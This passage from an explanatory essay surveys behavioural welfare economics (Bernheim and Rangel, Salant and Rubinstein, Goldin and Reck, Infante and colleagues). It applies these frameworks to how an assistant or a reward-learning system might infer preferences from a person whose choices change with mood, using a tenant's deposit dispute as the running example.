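Here $C(X,d)$ is the set of options she is willing to pick from the set $X$ under the ancillary condition $d$, and $G$ is the collection of choice situations that count. Suppose the tenant can also drop the matter.

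| Options | Calm choice | Angry choice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle or drop it | Settle | Settle | Settling beats dropping it |
| Settle or sue | Settle | Sue | None |
| Drop it or sue | Drop it | Sue | None |
| All three | Settle | Sue | Consistent with the first row |

The assistant can rule out letting the matter drop, because in both modes she would rather settle than drop it. But the relation does not rank settling against suing, which is the choice the assistant faces.

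Bernheim and Rangel prove that the relation has no cycles, so no series of "improvements" can lead the assistant back to where it started. They also prove that any other relation that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs of options. However, adding choice situations to $G$ can remove verdicts but never add any. For example, if the assistant discovered a third, gloomy mode in which the tenant drops the matter, it would lose its only verdict.

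Noisy choices are a further difficulty for reward learning, because Bernheim and Rangel's relation ranks one option above another only if the second is never chosen when the first is available. Under the Boltzmann rule, a person picks every option some of the time, so the relation ranks nothing. A learner would have to apply the relation to the option the person favours in each mode, not to the choices she actually makes. If each mode has its own stable ranking and any set of options can come up in any mode, the relation then amounts to unanimity, ranking one option above another when every mode does.

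Scale changes do no harm under this version, since an alert rater and a tired one favour the same answers. A bias change leaves a limited set of comparisons undecided. If reluctance to read takes 1.5 points off every long answer in the evening, the rater's two modes disagree only when the long answer is better than the short one by less than 1.5 points.

### Is anger part of the choice or part of the outcome?

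Bernheim and Rangel test whether a feature belongs to an option by asking whether it would remain if a planner made the choice. A red car is just as red when a planner gives it to someone as when she picks it herself, so colour is part of the option. The moment at which she decides disappears once somebody else decides for her, so they class it as an ancillary condition.

Hunger and moods can be either part of the outcome or ancillary conditions of the choice. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as relevant to welfare because a meal's value depends on how hungry the person is when she eats it. In Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment, hunger on the day of delivery was therefore part of the outcome, while hunger a week earlier, when people ordered, was ancillary. Likewise, the tenant's anger on the morning she answers the letter is ancillary, but if settling would leave her resentful for a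 year, that resentment is part of the outcome.

*Decisions with Endogenous Frames* objects to the whole approach, arguing that frames matter for welfare even though a person can't control them at the moment she chooses.

### Grounds for discarding a choice

One can resolve conflicts between choices by removing some choice situations from $G$. The main reason Bernheim and Rangel accept for removing a situation is that the person misperceived her options. She may have overlooked some of them, forgotten a relevant fact or wrongly forecast what would follow. In their example, an American visitor to Britain looks left, sees a clear road and steps in front of a car coming from the right. He knows which side the British drive on and doesn't want to be hit, so his step into the road is a poor guide to what he wants. They define a choice as a mistake if the person made it in a suspect situation and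 her choices in sound situations contradict it.

When a person's choices conflict, other evidence can show that he misperceived the options in one case. A man might choose one option when he hears a description and another when he has to read part of it. If we learn that the room was dark, we should follow the choice he made when he heard the description. A test of what he knew, or his later statement that he had misread the form, could also reveal the mistake.

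They are more sceptical of two obvious ways to settle a conflict. The first is to ask the tenant which of her modes should decide. But she has to answer in some mode, and if she answers when calm, her answer is one more calm choice. Asking her which mode should answer that question raises the same problem again.

One could also go with whichever choice the tenant makes more often. But it is unclear what to count, since one can create more situations at will by varying their details. If she is calm for 95 percent of the week but angry nearly every time she thinks about the deposit, which mode is more common depends on whether one counts hours or the times she thinks about the deposit. A person may also see her options best in a rare condition.

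### A hot mode that is a mistake

The clearest case for discarding a mode comes from addiction. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) rests on three premises: addicts' drug use is often a mistake, past use makes them sensitive to cues that trigger the mistake, and they know about this weakness and try to manage it. For example, a man who has stopped drinking may take a longer route home to avoid his old bar, but order a beer if he ends up inside.

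In their later paper, Bernheim and Rangel explain why the order at the bar should not count. The brain has a system that learns which cues predict which rewards, and they cite evidence that repeated drug use makes this system malfunction when the cues are present. The man then wrongly predicts what the beer will do for him, much as the visitor was wrong about the road. Bernheim and Rangel would judge his preferences by what he chooses away from the cues, including any steps he takes in advance to restrict his later choices.

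The argument depends on the malfunction; his being in a "hot" state would not be enough. This distinction matters because cues affect much more than addiction. *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior* models a person as two selves and applies the same mechanism to sudden reversals in saving, risk-taking and generosity. Suppose a photograph of a flooded village leads a woman to give $50 when she had planned to give nothing. The photograph may have distorted her judgement or made her notice something she cares about. A model can predict the donation without showing which of these happened, and the neuroscience of addiction doesn't apply to her case.

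### What is lost when nobody records the mode

Salant and Rubinstein (2008) independently developed a similar framework in *(A, f)*. They describe a choice by a set of options $A$ and a frame $f$, which can include a deadline or a mood. They study what an observer can learn with and without knowing $f$.

In one of their examples, a man ranks three options $x$, $y$ and $z$ in that order. In a good mood he picks the best one available, and in a bad mood he picks the worst. An observer who ignores his mood sees him sometimes choose each option in every pair, but only $x$ or $z$ from all three. No single ranking can produce this pattern, even if it leaves some pairs unranked. Bernheim and Rangel's relation leaves every pair unranked, so $y$ counts as acceptable even though he never picks it from all three.

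When his moods are recorded, his choices fit a simple pattern in which he follows his true ranking in the good mood and reverses it in the bad one, though they also fit the opposite pattern.

Salant and Rubinstein give a more practical example, in which a person examines only the first few options that catch her eye and picks the best of those. When the number she examines varies, the relation puts one option above another only if she both prefers it and notices it sooner, so it treats noticeability exactly as it treats preference. It therefore can't rank the two packs for the shopper who grabbed the flashy peanuts in a hurry and would have bought the cheaper pack at leisure. Someone who knew that she saw only one pack when she was in a hurry could rank them. Knowing how the mode changed her search is more useful here than knowing which mode she was in.

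Salant and Rubinstein also have reservations about the whole exercise of reading well-being from choice, which they regard as a strong assumption.

### Learning from people whom the frame doesn't move

Both frameworks work best when researchers can observe the same person in every mode, but often they see only one choice per person. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much researchers can still infer about a group's preferences from such data.

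Suppose 50 percent of employees join a pension plan when they have to opt in, and 85 percent when they are enrolled unless they opt out. The 50 percent who opted in went against the default, so they would presumably have stayed in the plan under the other rule too. The 15 percent who opted out also went against the default. Together, 65 percent of employees would choose the same way under both rules, and the share of these consistent choosers who prefer the plan is

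$$\frac{0.50}{0.50 + (1 - 0.85)} \approx 77\%$$

The other 35 percent take whatever the default is, so their choices don't reveal whether they want the plan. The share of all employees who want it is therefore between 50 percent, if none of this group does, and 85 percent, if all of them do.

The calculation needs four assumptions.

1. The default doesn't change what anyone wants. Someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer is not showing a framing effect, because the season changes what each is worth to her.
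2. Which default an employee faces is unrelated to how she would choose, as it would be if the company had tossed a coin.
3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
4. The default pulls everyone in the same direction, so nobody joins only when joining is *not* the default.

If the fourth assumption fails, 77 percent becomes a minimum. Suppose 10 percent of employees are contrarians who always reject the default. They account for 10 of the 50 percent who opt in and 10 of the 15 percent who opt out. That leaves 45 percent of employees who are truly consistent, of whom 40 points, or 89 percent, prefer the plan. The data alone would show only that at least 35 percent of the whole workforce prefer it.

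Goldin and Reck applied the method to records of 9,887 employees at a large American health care and insurance firm that changed its default in April 1998. Enrolment was 49.1 percent under the old default and 85.9 percent under the new one. By the same arithmetic, 63.2 percent were consistent and 77.7 percent of those preferred to enrol.

The inconsistent employees probably had different preferences from the consistent ones. When employees were grouped by similar pay, age, sex and race, groups with a larger share of consistent employees also had a larger share who preferred the plan. With the other characteristics held constant, employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000. Goldin and Reck estimated that 71 percent of the inconsistent employees preferred to enrol, assuming that consistent and inconsistent employees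 within each group were equally likely to prefer the plan.

That estimate could still be too high or too low, depending on why people follow defaults. If they do so out of general habit, comparing similar people may be adequate. If they override a default only when enough is at stake for them, those who follow it care least and may be more evenly split in their preferences. Under a model that assumes this, the estimate for inconsistent employees fell to 56 percent. The estimates for the whole workforce were closer together, at 75 and 69 percent.

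Young, low-paid employees mostly preferred not to enrol. They may have been short-sighted under both defaults, which would violate the third assumption. But staying out may have been sensible for them, because the employer's contributions became theirs only after two years, and the groups least keen on the plan were also the most likely to have left by then.

Goldin and Reck suggest varying something that makes people more or less susceptible to a frame without changing what they want, such as time pressure. In an invented example, 40 percent of customers let a company use their data when they must opt in, and 65 percent do when they must opt out. By the formula, 75 percent are consistent, and 53 percent of those want to share. If more time to decide narrows the two rates to 45 and 50 percent, then 95 percent are consistent, and only 47 percent of those want to share. A quarter of the 20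 percent whom the extra time made consistent want to share, so there appeared to be a majority for sharing only because the first calculation left them out.

This method's assumptions may not hold for modes of reasoning. Hunger may change what people want, which would violate the first assumption. Companies can randomly assign raters to morning or evening sessions, but nobody randomly assigns anger outside a laboratory, and people are often angry for a reason that bears on the choice. The fourth assumption also looks doubtful, given the evidence that anger's effect on risk-taking differs between men and women.

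The method doesn't resolve the tenant's case either. Her choice changes with her mood in this example, so the assistant would have to infer her preference from tenants who would make the same choice, whether to settle or sue, in any mood. That might support a guess about what tenants like her prefer on average, but it gives little reason to override either of her own choices.

### Is there a preference underneath?

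Goldin and Reck assume that inconsistent people have a preference, which the frame hides. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise that assumption across behavioural economics. They argue that economists who try to strip out the effects of psychology and recover what a person "really" wants are picturing a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons, or why it should have the authority to speak for the whole person.

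Their examples pose a problem for anyone hoping to correct a bias. In a 1990 experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being given a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, so the pair of answers looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. The snack experiment also doesn't show whether a person should get the apple or the Mars bar.

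Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When several companies sell identical electricity and a customer picks a more expensive tariff, we can safely say she would rather pay less. Price gives the tariffs an objective order, which mugs and snacks lack. Measuring happiness wouldn't give them one, because people's reports of their happiness also depend on what they happen to be thinking about.

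Psychologists had reached a similar view earlier. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people often choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic and others concluded that people often have only constructed preferences, the kind Ghafouri and colleagues saw in some chatbot ratings. On this view, the calm tenant and the angry tenant each constructed an answer, and the assistant has no third answer to uncover.

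Bernheim defended his approach against such critics in 2021. He built on *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim 2008), which argued that his and Rangel's method doesn't need hidden preferences because it defines welfare by what people choose. One may defer to choices because they track well-being, because governments that defer to them tend to govern better, or because people's choices deserve respect in themselves.

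He even gives an argument against recovering true preferences. Suppose a man always splits a prize equally with his partner because he would feel guilty otherwise. He might be happiest if someone else gave him the whole prize, since he would have the money without the guilt. No experiment with his choices can reveal this, because asking someone else to impose the unequal split would also make him feel guilty. An assistant that makes decisions for people could face this case quite often.

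The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. If one person gave both valuations of the mug, Bernheim and Rangel's relation would rank the mug above any sum under $3.12 and below any sum over $7.12, and leave the sums in between unranked. Infante and colleagues could hardly attribute that range to an inner rational agent. The real disagreement starts when someone shrinks $G$ by declaring a choice mistaken. We can establish that the visitor stepping into the road is making a mistake without a theory of what he ought to want. But calling the hungry woman's judgement distorted when she orders a Mars bar assumes that the judgement she makes when full is the accurate one.

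*The Econ within or the Econ above* tries to rescue the idea of purified preferences by defining them through coherence, or how well a person's attitudes fit together. This avoids the psychological objection because it doesn't assume an agent inside the person. But "always settle" and "always sue" are both coherent, so the tenant's assistant would need something more to choose between them.

### Should the calm mode decide?

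The rule that a person's calm choices are the ones that should count fails in several ordinary cases. Many people would tell the assistant to wait until the tenant has calmed down and then do as she says, which is often good advice about when to post a letter.

Fear of a real danger is the simplest case. A hiker at home calmly plans a route across a frozen lake. Halfway over, she hears the ice crack, becomes frightened and wants to turn back. A navigation assistant that followed her calm choice would tell her to keep going. Bernheim and Rangel's framework handles this well because it defines the options partly by the information available. Before the crack, she chose to walk over ice that seemed sound, so her two choices concern different options and don't conflict.

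A fear of flying is a harder case, because the frightened passenger has learned nothing new. If she thinks the plane has a one in ten chance of crashing, she has misperceived her options, and the assistant has grounds to discount her refusal to board. But she may know the odds and still expect to spend three hours in terror. She will feel that terror whoever books the ticket, so by Bernheim and Rangel's test it is part of the flight. She is more likely to leave it out when she chooses calmly, because of the hot-cold empathy gap.

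A mode such as grief can be a good guide to one decision and a bad guide to another. Suppose a man calmly planned the cheapest possible funeral for his father while his father was still healthy. After the death, he wants music, flowers and all his father's friends there. He will still be grieving at the funeral, and he now knows something about the loss that he could only guess at before. In the same week, he wants to sell the family house because he can't bear to walk through it. He will live with the sale for decades, mostly in other moods, so his grief is a much weaker guide to that choice.

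Anger can affect the tenant's decision in two ways, and the assistant can look for each. One is by distorting her estimate of her chances in court. Suppose she has a 60 percent chance of winning back the full $1,000, and going to court costs $100. Suing is then worth $500 on average, less than the $600 settlement offer. If anger makes her think her chances are 80 percent, suing seems worth $700. The assistant can show her the true odds, and if she then prefers to settle even while angry, her two modes of reasoning no longer disagree.

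She might instead agree about the odds and say that making the landlord answer for himself is worth $200 to her. Suing is then again worth $700 to her, but there is no false belief to correct. Perhaps she had avoided thinking about the injustice when she was calm because it was unpleasant. Perhaps she will no longer care by the time of the hearing, and so won't get the $200 of value she expects. Asking her again in a month would help show whether she will still care, if the landlord's offer stays open that long. If her preference still changes with her mood, nothing in her choices makes the calm preference her true one.

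A company that removes labels from upset raters is applying the same rule. A rater may be upset because the chatbot replied coldly to a bereaved user, in which case the company needs her low score. Or she may be upset by fifty earlier conversations about abuse, which have nothing to do with the reply she is scoring. A record of her mood when she gave the score would look the same in both cases, so the company would also need to know how she felt before she opened the pair.
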